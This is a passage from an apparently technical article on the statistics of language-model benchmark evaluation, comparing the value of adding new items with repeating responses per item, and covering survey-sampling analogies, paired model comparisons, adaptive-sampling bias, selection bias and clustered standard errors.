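Survey statisticians solved this problem decades before language models existed. *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) describes surveys run in about 80 countries. The survey team first picks small areas from a census list. Staff travel to each area, list all its households, and interview people in some of them. Adding an area requires more travel and another list, while adding an interview in an area the team already covers is cheap.

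If an area costs c_1 and an interview costs c_2, the best number of interviews per area is approximately

√( (c_1 / c_2) × ((1 − ρ) / ρ) )

Here ρ measures how similar people in the same area are. The ratio (1 − ρ)/ρ is the within-area variance divided by the between-area variance, so this is the formula for K with areas in place of items and interviews in place of responses.

Aliaga and Ren take their solution from Cochran's 1977 textbook on sampling. *clusOpt2*, Valliant, Dever and Kreuter's manual page for a program that does the calculation, cites a 1953 textbook by Hansen, Hurwitz and Madow. The effective sample size also comes from survey sampling, where statisticians call its denominator, 1 + (K − 1)ρ, the design effect.

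The formula gives quite different designs for surveys and for most benchmarks. Across 48 of the surveys, the average ρ was 0.06, and an area typically cost 20 to 25 times as much as an interview, which makes 18 to 20 women per area the best number. Women in the same area differ from one another almost as much as women in the whole country, so the eighteenth interview still adds a lot. At a cost ratio of 20 and the median ρ from the LeetCode data, the best number of responses per problem is about 3, because a language model's second attempt at a problem usually gets the same mark as its first.

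A survey in Laos lost efficiency by sampling too many households per village, which is like running too many repeats per item. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, estimated that adding a rural village cost $149 and adding a household cost $24. The ratio of about 6 was unusually low because interviewers stayed for a month to help households keep spending diaries. The survey covered 15 households per village, mainly for practical reasons, although eight or nine would have been best for many of its estimates. The rural design had 98% of the best possible efficiency at a ρ of 0.05, but only 70% at a ρ of 0.25. Benchmarks often have a ρ much higher than 0.25, so excess repeats waste more of their budget.

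Pettersson and Sisouphanthong also warn that the formula looks more precise than it is. The costs are rough estimates, and each survey question has its own ρ and so its own best number of households. Similarly, each model has its own ρ on a benchmark. At a cost ratio of 100, the best K for the LeetCode models ranges from about 2 to 8, so an evaluator using one K for all of them has to compromise.

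### Testing a group of students with one question each

A school system that wants to estimate the average ability of its students faces a similar choice, since it can test many students briefly or a few students at length. The students correspond to the benchmark's items, and the questions each student answers correspond to the repeated responses to an item.

*Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (Jewsbury, 2026) traces the idea of using short tests to estimate group averages to a 1962 paper by Frederic Lord. Two large testing programmes, the American NAEP and the international PISA, use this approach. Each student answers only part of a large pool of questions, and the programmes report results for groups, not individuals.

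Jewsbury derives an approximate standard error for the group average with N students who answer k questions each:

√( (variance of ability + measurement error of one question / k) / N )

The variance of a group's average test score has the same structure as the variance of a benchmark score, with students in place of items and questions in place of repeats. Adding questions per student reduces only the measurement error, while adding students also reduces the sampling error. In Jewsbury's simulations, 1,000 students with one question each gave a more precise average than 100 students with 40 questions each. By the formula, the standard errors are about 0.06 and 0.10 standard deviations of ability, even though the second design collects four times as many answers. A standard error of 0.05 requires about 500 students with 10 questions each (5,000 answers) or about 400 students with 100 questions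 each (40,000 answers).

Jewsbury then checked the result on real answers from the 2005 NAEP mathematics test for eighth-grade students. The data covered 9,542 students who each answered at least 30 questions. Jewsbury repeatedly drew a sample of students, kept a small random subset of each student's answers, and estimated the group average from them. The estimates had almost no bias, even with a single answer per student. A sample of 250 students needed roughly nine answers each to match the precision of 1,000 students with one answer each.

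Researchers often use much longer tests than this because they apply a standard meant for individual scores. A common rule is that reliability should exceed 0.90, which usually takes 35 to 50 questions. That makes sense for decisions about one student, but it is wasted effort if only the group average matters. Benchmark users make the same mistake if they demand a precise p_i for every item when they only want μ.

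In the mirror case, different students answer different questions, so Jewsbury has to know each question's difficulty in advance and assume that abilities follow a bell curve. With one answer per student, the estimate depends heavily on that curve. A benchmark with one response per item doesn't need such an assumption, because the plain average of the marks is an unbiased estimate of population accuracy however the p_i are distributed.

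### Experiments that compared allocations

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested the choice on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Messing used 200 questions, three models and four wordings of the prompt, and simulated three ways of spending the same number of calls:

- asking each question three times with one wording
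- asking each question once with one wording, to cover as many questions as possible
- using a pilot of 30 questions to estimate the sources of variance, and then spending each call where it would reduce the error most

In the variance breakdown, differences between questions made up 79.9% of the variance of the estimated score, with 72.2% from differences within categories and 7.7% from differences between them. Another 10.5% came from questions that were unusually hard or easy for one model. Wording effects together made up 2.7%. These shares are for an average over 288 responses per question. Averaging removed nearly all the response noise, so the shares overstate how much of a single mark's variance comes from the question.

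The comparison of errors is better evidence. At every budget, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the guided design, which used its calls on new questions first. The simple formula predicts a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7, because the repeated design covers a third as many questions. The factors above 1.7 probably come from larger budgets, where the guided design also averaged over several wordings.

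Messing's main result is that the guided design roughly halved the error compared with asking each question once. This applies only to larger budgets, after both designs had used all the questions. The one-wording design then had no use for more calls, so its error stopped falling, while the guided design used them to test other wordings. The result therefore supports varying the wording once the questions run out, and is consistent with covering the questions first.

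A second experiment by Messing shows a limit of the two-term variance formula. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, other language models judge whether each response is acceptable. Differences between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses made up a further 16.7%. A lenient judge raises the scores on many items at once, so neither more items nor more repeats will correct for it. With the same budget, using fewer items and more judges reduced the standard error by 9%. Repeated calls with the same settings still gave little benefit for their cost. Three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats of each judgement gained only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

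Earlier evidence comes from human ratings of machine translations. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a fixed number of ratings should cover n documents once or n/2 documents twice. The study used 181 English documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Three professional translators rated every translation.

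Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured ranking stability as the share of study pairs in which every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study pointed the same way in the second. In both languages, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice. They therefore recommend one rater per item when the budget is fixed.

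A second rating in this experiment comes from a different person judging the same translation, so it averages out differences between raters, not randomness in the translation system. The trade-off has the same form because a second rating adds no new document. The raters were experienced professionals, and Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not apply to amateurs, whose ratings may be noisier.

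Repeats matter more when the goal is an accurate score for each individual translation. Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015) concluded that each translation needs at least 15 ratings from non-expert crowd workers for its average score to be accurate.

Studies of search engine evaluation found a similar result. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites studies by Sanderson and Zobel and by Webber and colleagues showing that, for the same amount of human judging, covering more search topics can improve comparisons between systems.

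### Setting aside some responses for repeats

An evaluator who also needs an error bar for benchmark accuracy, or an estimate of ρ, can run a small random subset of the items more than once.

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this helps for a fixed set of tasks. They used 880 coding tasks with five recorded runs each, and tried to estimate the average over all 4,400 runs from 1,100 of them. With one run per task, a valid interval has to be wide even if the five runs always agree and the estimate is exactly right.

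One method runs every task once, then runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time. If the two runs of a task rarely disagree, the evaluator can justify a narrower confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs at the same 95% confidence level, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

Repeating a small share of the items makes the estimate of population accuracy only slightly less precise. In the example with 1,000 responses and evenly spread p_i, using 800 items and asking 200 of them twice raises the standard error from 1.6 to 1.7 points. The evaluator can then use the 200 pairs to estimate the within-item variance with a standard error of about 10% of its value.

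Such an estimate is good enough to plan the rest of an evaluation. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three responses per problem on half of their problems to predict ρ for the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. An error of 0.08 remained even with all five responses, because the two halves contained different problems. They recommend running a small pilot of this kind, checking whether more repeats would help, and spending the remaining money on new problems.

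## When repeating items is worth the cost

New items are more useful than repeats when new items are free and the evaluator wants one model's average accuracy. Repeats are more useful when the evaluator has no new items left, is comparing two similar models on the same test, or must guarantee a score's precision. A single response per item can be useless for some metrics that depend on how the responses to each item vary.

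### When the items have run out

Once an evaluator has used every item in a benchmark, any further responses have to be repeats. Repeats improve the estimate of population accuracy until the remaining response noise, E[p(1 − p)]/K, is small compared with the between-item variance, Var(p).

The number of responses worth collecting per item depends on r, the within-item variance divided by the between-item variance. With K responses per item, the standard error is √(1 + r/K) times what it would be with unlimited repeats. It is within 10% of that limit when K is 5r and within 5% when K is 10r. If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 2 and ten responses per item are enough for most purposes. In the LeetCode data, r was about 0.28, so two were enough.

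The standard error for population accuracy can stay high however many times each problem is repeated. The two AIME papers from one year have 30 problems in total. If the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error for population accuracy is 9.1 points with one response per problem and 5.4 points with 64. For benchmark accuracy, the same 64 responses reduce the standard error from 7.5 to 0.9 points, and further repeats would keep reducing it.

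Many benchmarks for agents are this small or not much larger. Wang suspects that people accept them because nobody can solve a hard task by guessing. One success on a famous open problem would be convincing, but only because success was so unlikely beforehand. When models solve tasks fairly often, an evaluation needs the usual sample size, however hard the tasks are. Wang suggests getting more information from each attempt, as interviewers do when they look at how a candidate solved a problem and not only at the answer.

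### Comparing two models on the same items

In a paired comparison, the evaluator gives two models the same items and averages the differences between their scores. An item that is hard for both models lowers both scores, so it has little effect on the difference. Randomness in the responses doesn't cancel, because each model's responses are sampled independently of the other's.

Call the models X and Y, and let d_i be X's per-prompt accuracy on item i minus Y's. With K responses per item from each model, the variance of the difference between their scores is

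Var(d)/n + (W_X + W_Y)/(nK)

where W_X and W_Y are the two within-item variances. The first term depends on how similar the models are:

Var(d) = Var(p_X) + Var(p_Y) − 2 Cov(p_X, p_Y)

The covariance, Cov, is large when the same items are hard for both models. If their per-prompt accuracies differ by the same amount on every item, Var(d) is zero and only response noise remains. If the models were tested on separate sets of items, or if the evaluator has only their total scores, the covariance term drops out and the standard error is larger.

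Miller uses this variance to calculate the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect, given a chosen significance level and power. At a 5% significance level, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no difference. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the calculated size 80% of the time. With these choices, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power.

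Miller's example has 198 items, with each model's p_i evenly spread and a correlation of 0.5 between them. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses 1/9 for Var(d), but the stated correlation gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. Repeats therefore help slightly more than Miller reports.

The table extends the example to other correlations and adds a design that uses the same number of responses on new items. Entries are the smallest detectable differences, in percentage points.

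| Correlation between the models' p_i | 198 items, one response | 198 items, ten responses | 1,980 items, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (or separate items) | 14.1 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 12.9 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Pairing makes little difference with one response per item, even for very similar models, because most of the variance is response noise. With ten responses per item, pairing halves the smallest detectable difference at a correlation of 0.9.

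New items are still at least as good as repeats in every row, but pairing makes the gap so small that even a modest cost for new items can make repeats the better choice. If an item costs 100 times as much as a response, the best K in this example is about 14 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 32 at 0.9.

Miller also suggests that a new benchmark have at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969. The figure of 969 assumes that the responses add no noise, as when the evaluator reads p_i from the token probabilities. With sampled responses and Var(d) = 1/12, the evaluator needs about 3,630 items with one response each, or about 1,020 items with ten.

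### How much noise real comparisons contain

Wang measured these variances for many pairs of language models on many benchmarks, using millions of marks on individual questions. The "all-pairs" method compares every model with every other one and estimates the item noise, the response noise and their total for each pair. Wang plots only pairs with fairly close scores, because telling a very strong model from a very weak one doesn't require a statistical test.

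On MATH500, the response noise was typically about twice the item noise. Wang measures both as standard errors, so the response variance is about four times the item variance, as in the 0.5 row of the table. Unlimited repeats would remove about four-fifths of the total variance and cut the standard error by a little more than half.

The ratio of response noise to item noise was much larger in a training experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, and the response noise was about six times the item noise, which made its variance about 36 times as large. With 36 responses per problem instead of one, the developers could detect a difference about a quarter as large.

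The experiment also shows how much a few repeats can help. With one response per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual 1.96 threshold for significance. Averaging the marks from five consecutive checkpoints (versions of each model saved during training) raised it to 3.5. This is close to the 3.6 that the measured noise ratio predicts for five true repeats, although the models changed slightly between checkpoints.

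The spread of scores along a training curve reflects only response noise. Item noise is very small when comparing two versions of one model, so this spread gives roughly the right error bar for the comparison.

Wang analyzes two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" means repeating each problem enough times to remove most of the response noise.

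| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

These differences are smaller than Miller's would be, because they only have to be large enough to count as significant once observed. If the true difference is exactly 8 points, a test with an 8-point threshold will miss it about half the time.

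With one response per item, the standard error of the paired difference between two models with similar scores was close to √(s(1 − s)/n), the usual standard error of one model's score s on n items. A leaderboard reader can therefore judge the gap between two such models without their item-level marks. Treating the scores as independent would give a standard error 1.4 times as large.

Wang explains this by assuming that each item has the same p_i for both models and that the p_i follow a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ. For a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the between-item share of a single mark's variance is 1/(a + b + 1), which is one half here. Each model's variance is therefore μ(1 − μ)/2 between items and the same within them. In the paired difference, the between-item parts cancel and the two within-item parts add up to μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of one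 model's mark.

The even split is only an approximation. The between-item share is one third for evenly spread p_i, and its median was 0.74 in the LeetCode data. Wang also found that the p_i of stronger models tend to lie closer to 0 and 1 than those of weaker models.

The regularity does not hold on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing. If every p_i is 0.25, all the variance is response noise and the paired difference has twice the predicted variance. Some Llama results had more item noise than expected because the models repeated themselves more than they should have, probably because of faulty settings. All of Wang's data came from right-or-wrong scoring, so graded scores may behave differently.

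Repeats can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model is half a point better on every item, enough responses will reveal it, even though no user would notice. An evaluator should therefore decide how large a difference would matter before choosing K.

### Proving how precise a score is

An evaluator may have a very accurate score for a fixed benchmark but be unable to show that it is accurate. Cheng and colleagues study this problem for a set of tasks with several planned runs each, using the average over all planned runs as the target. They require a 95% interval that contains this average at least 95% of the time, whatever the pattern of outcomes.

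Suppose an evaluator has 880 tasks with five planned runs each, carries out one randomly chosen run per task, and sees 370 successes, or 42%. In one case, the five runs of every task agree, so the true average equals the observed 42%. In another, exactly two of the five runs succeed on every task, so the true average is 40% and the observed rate is slightly high by chance. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases from single marks, just as single marks couldn't distinguish models A and B. A valid interval has to be wide enough to allow for both.

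Running some of the tasks a second time shows whether their results vary between runs. If two of a task's five runs succeed, a random pair of its runs disagrees 60% of the time. Among 220 repeated tasks, the evaluator would expect about 132 disagreements if every task were like this, and none if each task's runs all gave the same result. Seeing few or no disagreements rules out large errors from the runs that the evaluator didn't carry out.

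Cheng and colleagues proved how fast the interval can shrink when every task's runs agree. With one run per task, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve the interval's width. If the evaluator also repeats a fixed share of the tasks, twice as many are enough. No valid method can shrink the interval at a faster rate, even if it uses earlier results to decide which run to do next.

The 30.6% median reduction in width described earlier came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. To reach an average width of 4 points there, the median configuration needed 1,100 runs with this design and 1,760 with random sampling.

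Part of the advantage comes from covering every task, but the disagreement count has a larger effect on interval width. With the same runs, a method that ignored disagreements gave intervals more than twice as wide for the median configuration. The advantage over random sampling levelled off at about 220 repeats. With 440 or 880, the median reduction was only slightly larger, at 32–33%.

The design did much worse on longer evaluations. It gave narrower intervals than random sampling in 6 of 144 comparisons for agent tasks with up to two attempts per run, and in 27 of 528 for runs of up to 1,000 responses. In these tests, the evaluator had to reserve enough budget for every run to reach its maximum length. The benefit is therefore clearest for short tasks on which a model's results are consistent.

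An evaluator who wants population accuracy doesn't need repeats for this purpose, because single marks already give its error bar.

### Metrics that depend on the spread of responses

Several studies of human ratings seem to contradict the advice to prefer new items. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied tasks on which people often disagree, such as judging how toxic a comment is. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings and then simulated human raters and two models. One model's responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were slightly distorted. They simulated K human ratings and K responses from each model for every item, then tested whether the better model's advantage was statistically significant.

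For some metrics, collecting up to 100 ratings per item worked better than spreading the same total over more items. One such metric is the distance between the average human rating and the model's average response on each item, averaged over all items. Another uses the earth mover's distance between the human ratings and the model's responses. For a metric that only counted how often each model was closer to the human ratings, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

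The expected mark on an item is p_i whether the evaluator collects one response or a hundred, so random errors on different items cancel when the marks are averaged. But random variation always increases a distance, and adding items doesn't remove the excess.

Suppose half of all people would call a comment toxic. Model X calls it toxic 50% of the time and model Y 60% of the time, so their true distances from human opinion are 0 and 0.1. With one human rating and one response per model, each model has a 50% chance of disagreeing with the human, so the expected distance is 0.5 for both. We couldn't tell which model is closer even with a million comments like this one. With 10 ratings and 10 responses per model, the expected distances are about 0.18 for X and 0.19 for Y. With 100 of each, they are about 0.06 and 0.10, and the difference is much easier to see.

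Repeats can hide differences between models when each model's most common answer is scored against the majority opinion. If 80% of people call a comment toxic, a model that calls it toxic 80% of the time and one that does so 65% of the time will both nearly always have "toxic" as their most common answer after enough responses.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found this contrast in *Forest vs Tree*, using simulations based on five sets of ratings. They looked for the smallest total number of ratings that made the difference between two models significant, and for the number of ratings per item (K) that worked best at that total. "Total variation" measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from that of the human raters.

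| Ratings data | Majority accuracy: total ratings | Majority accuracy: best K | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 answer categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 answer categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

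In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) likewise advise practitioners that more items are generally better for checking whether a model matches the majority, while more raters are better for capturing the range of opinion.

The large values of K in the last column deserve some caution. With 1,000 ratings and 120 per item, the test covers only about eight items, and in the last row it covers one. This can work in the simulation because the worse model is distorted on every item, so almost any item can reveal the difference. Real models may differ on some kinds of items and not on others, and eight items would be too few to show much about which kinds. Pandita and colleagues also note that they didn't check their results against newly collected ratings.

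These simulations treat every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many items. A strict rater therefore shifts many results at once, as a lenient model judge does. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this dependence, using data that identify the raters. For majority accuracy on the toxicity comments, the smallest sufficient total rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The best K for majority accuracy also varied more in this study. It was 1 for toxicity, 40 for the chatbot conversations and, in an analysis that ignored the dependence, 100 for offensiveness across cultures. The rule that majority accuracy needs only one or two ratings per item is therefore unreliable.

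The same problem arises when an evaluator measures how much a model judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. With few calls per wording, chance alone can make two wordings seem to produce different verdicts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by labelling identical instructions as different wordings. With two calls per wording, the uncorrected measure of the wording effect was 0.041, although the true effect was zero. After a correction based on how often two calls with the same wording agree, it was −0.005.

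The correction also reversed a comparison between two judges. A Qwen model seemed more sensitive to wording than a Gemma model before the correction (0.025 against 0.019), but much less sensitive after it (0.005 against 0.018). The reversal is fairly secure for the 50 items in the test, but the interval that allows for other items just includes zero. Like the correction for small K in a table of marks, this one needs at least two calls under identical conditions.

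### Giving some items more repeats than others

So far, every item has had the same number of responses, apart from the randomly chosen second runs. An evaluator who wants benchmark accuracy could instead concentrate repeats on the items where the model is inconsistent, since they are wasted on items it always gets right or always gets wrong.

If item i gets K_i responses, the variance of the estimated benchmark accuracy is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)/K_i over the n items, divided by n². For a fixed total number of responses, this variance is smallest when K_i is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), the standard deviation of a single mark on item i. Survey statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation.

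For two items with per-prompt accuracies of 0.5 and 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. The best way to divide 16 responses is therefore 10 and 6, which gives the estimated mean accuracy a variance of 0.0100, compared with 0.0106 for 8 and 8. The variance isn't very sensitive to the split, so the gain is small.

The possible gain for a whole benchmark depends on how many items give consistent results. If the p_i are spread evenly, the ideal allocation reduces the variance by only 7%. For the beta distribution that Zhou and colleagues fitted to GPT-4.1 on LeetCode, it reduces the variance by 57% and the standard error by about a third. These figures assume that the evaluator already knows every p_i. In practice, the evaluator has to use some of the responses to estimate the variances. For population accuracy, unequal repeats don't change the between-item term of the variance, so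 adding new items is usually still better.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) develops an adaptive method for judges that give numerical scores, such as helpfulness ratings. The method is designed to keep the largest error on any single item small. To do this, the evaluator has to give every item's average score the same variance, so the number of calls for each item should be proportional to the variance of a single score rather than to its standard deviation, as in Neyman's rule. In the two-item example, this would give about 12 responses to the first item and 4 to the second.

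Their method first makes the same number of calls for every item. Each later call goes to the item with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. The method uses a deliberately high estimate of each variance so that it doesn't make too few calls for an item whose first few scores happened to agree.

Saha and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 1,000 prompts with responses, using two small judge models and four qualities such as correctness and verbosity. With equal budgets, it had a smaller worst-item error than equal allocation in every comparison. They conclude that it achieves the same error with about half the calls, but their results support this only roughly. With 50,000 calls, its error was lower than that of equal allocation with 100,000 calls in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and higher in the other four, by up to about 22%.

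The method also needs far more repeats than most benchmarks collect. Its equal-allocation phase used about 20 calls per item. Shortening this phase to about 11 calls made the variance estimates less reliable, and after 50,000 calls the method was no better than equal allocation. Two or three responses per item give an evaluator almost no basis for allocating calls adaptively. If p_i is 0.5, two responses get the same mark half of the time, which makes the item look perfectly consistent.

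### Choosing repeats after seeing the results

Using early results to decide where to sample can also bias the score. Suppose an evaluator tests model B, which has a p_i of 0.6 on every item, and reruns only the items the model failed, perhaps suspecting a technical fault. The evaluator averages the two marks on each of those items. The 60% of items that the model solved the first time keep a mark of 1, and the rest average 0.3, since their first mark was 0 and their expected second mark is 0.6. The expected score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, which is 12 points too high however many items the test has.

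A rule that treats successes and failures alike can have the same problem. Suppose the evaluator collects two responses per item, and two more only if the first two disagree. On an item with p_i = 0.7, the first two are both correct 49% of the time, and the item then scores 1. They disagree 42% of the time, and the four marks then average 0.6. The item's expected score is 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.742, about four points too high. On an item with p_i = 0.3, it is about four points too low. These errors cancel if the p_i are spread symmetrically around 0.5, but not for a model that gets most items right.

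Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing all the runs at random before seeing any outcomes, and their proof that the interval is valid relies on this. An evaluator who wants to adapt the number of repeats can use the first responses only to set each K_i, then calculate the score from fresh responses to every item. The average of each item's fresh marks is an unbiased estimate of p_i, but the evaluator has to generate the first responses without counting them in the score.

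## What makes a set of items representative

Adding items brings a score closer to population accuracy only if the items are a random sample of the population. Most benchmark authors instead use questions they can find or write, so the score estimates accuracy on questions of that kind, which may differ by several points from accuracy on the questions a user cares about.

### Where benchmark items come from

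We can picture the unseen population of questions that Miller assumes by imagining that the benchmark's creators repeat their whole procedure, with the same sources, writers and filters, and end up with a different set of questions. The standard error for population accuracy describes how much the score would vary between such sets. For a benchmark made from medical licensing exams, it accounts for which exam questions happened to be included, but not for the difference between exam questions and the questions that doctors ask at work.

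*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 43% included at least some new items written by hand, 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38% used human exams or other existing sources, and 31% included items generated with language models. Many combined several sources. The table shows how the items were chosen.

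| How the authors chose items | Used at least partly | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick items to cover it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep the items that meet certain rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take a dataset that is easy to get | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define a range of tasks and draw from it at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% is the sum of two figures in the article's results. Elsewhere, the article gives a total of 27.0% for convenience sampling. Convenience sampling was more common than random sampling by either count.

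Every source leaves out some kinds of question. Exam authors need questions that a person can answer in limited time and a marker can score. Crowd workers wrote the questions for reading tests such as SQuAD while looking at the passage, so their questions often reuse its wording, whereas someone with a real question hasn't seen the answer. Experts write questions about their own fields. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub, but an issue is usable only if the project has tests that can check a fix.

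The set of items can also change over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding problems from programming contests. Newer models have attempted all 1,055 problems, but some older ones attempted only the 713 or 880 that existed when they were tested. Their scores are therefore based on different sets of problems, which may differ in difficulty.

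### Why more items don't remove selection bias

Selection bias is the difference between a model's average accuracy on the kind of items that the authors collect and its population accuracy. The expected squared error of a score is

bias² + variance

Only the variance shrinks as n grows.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME to illustrate the problem. Contestants can't use calculators, so the questions have numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's results on them may not predict how it handles larger numbers. Suppose an engineering firm wants to use a model for calculations, 70% of which involve convenient numbers and 30% awkward ones. The model's average accuracy is 0.75 on the convenient ones and 0.55 on the awkward ones, so its population accuracy is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.69. The firm can test the model, with one response per item, either on 5,000 exam questions, all with convenient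 numbers, or on 300 calculations drawn at random from its own files.

| Items | Expected score | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random calculations | 69% | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 exam questions | 75% | 6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 50,000 exam questions | 75% | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 |

The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error. The random 300 will give the closer estimate about 97% of the time, and even 60 random calculations would do as well on average as the 5,000 exam questions. The larger set also gives a misleading error bar. A score of 75% on 5,000 questions has a 95% interval from 73.8% to 76.2%, well above the true 69%, and the firm could not detect the error from the marks alone.

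The firm can't correct the bias by weighting the two kinds of question 70 to 30, because the exam has no questions with awkward numbers. Weighting also requires the firm to know which features of the questions matter.

Selection bias can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model's accuracy is 0.72 on convenient numbers and 0.68 on awkward ones. It does worse than the first model on the exam (72% against 75%) but better on the firm's own work (70.8% against 69%). Testing both models on the same items cancels a bias only to the extent that it affects them equally.

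### Items that come in groups

Benchmarks often contain clusters, which are groups of items from one source, such as ten questions about the same passage. One error in interpreting the passage may lead the model to answer all ten questions wrong, so they provide less information than ten questions about different passages.

The usual standard error ignores this relationship. The variance of an average of n marks s_1, …, s_n is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of marks, including each mark with itself, divided by n²:

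Var(score) = (1/n²) × Σ_i Σ_j Cov(s_i, s_j)

If the items are independent, only the terms with i = j remain, and they give the usual formula. If the evaluator has independently drawn clusters, the terms for pairs within a cluster also remain. The evaluator can estimate each of these covariances by the product of the two marks' deviations from the overall score, s̄. The products for one cluster add up to the square of its total deviation, so the clustered standard error is

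SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄))² )

where the outer sum runs over clusters and the inner sum over the items in cluster c.

For example, suppose a model answers two questions on each of three passages. It gets both right on two of the passages and both wrong on the third, so its score is 2/3. The questions' deviations from this score, summed within each passage, are 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. The squares of these sums add up to 8/3, so the standard error is √(8/3)/6, or 0.27. The usual formula, which treats the six questions as independent, gives 0.19. This example only illustrates the calculation, since three passages are far too few for a reliable standard error.

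Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent number of independent questions |
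|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |

Miller concludes that the intervals published for the Llama 3 models on reading tests of this kind are probably too narrow.

If every cluster has m items and the marks of two items in a cluster have a correlation of r, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r. The MGSM figures imply an r of about 0.28, so a problem in ten languages is worth 2.8 independent problems. RACE-H has just over three questions per passage and an r of about 0.1. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and an r of roughly 0.5, so more questions about the same passages would add almost no precision, while new passages would add much more. Even an unlimited number of questions about the same passages would be worth only about 1,090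 independent questions.

Repeated responses to one prompt are the extreme case of a cluster. They share the same p_i, so the covariance of their marks is Var(p). Different items in a cluster have separate per-prompt accuracies, whose covariance can't exceed Var(p) and is usually smaller. For repeats, r therefore reaches its upper limit, the intraclass correlation ρ, and the variance factor becomes 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Pooled error bars omit this factor.

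If an evaluation has several questions on each passage and several responses to each question, the evaluator can apply the clustered formula to all the scores, with passages as the clusters. This accounts for both kinds of dependence.

### Diminishing returns without obvious clusters

Items can be related without sharing a passage. A zoology test might cover birds thoroughly and leave out fish, or most of its questions might come from three authors with similar interests. If c is the average correlation between the marks of two items in such a test, n items are worth

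n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent items. This number approaches 1/c as n grows, so even a very small correlation matters on a large benchmark. With c = 0.001, 1,000 items are worth about 500 independent ones, 10,000 are worth about 909, and no number of items is worth more than 1,000.

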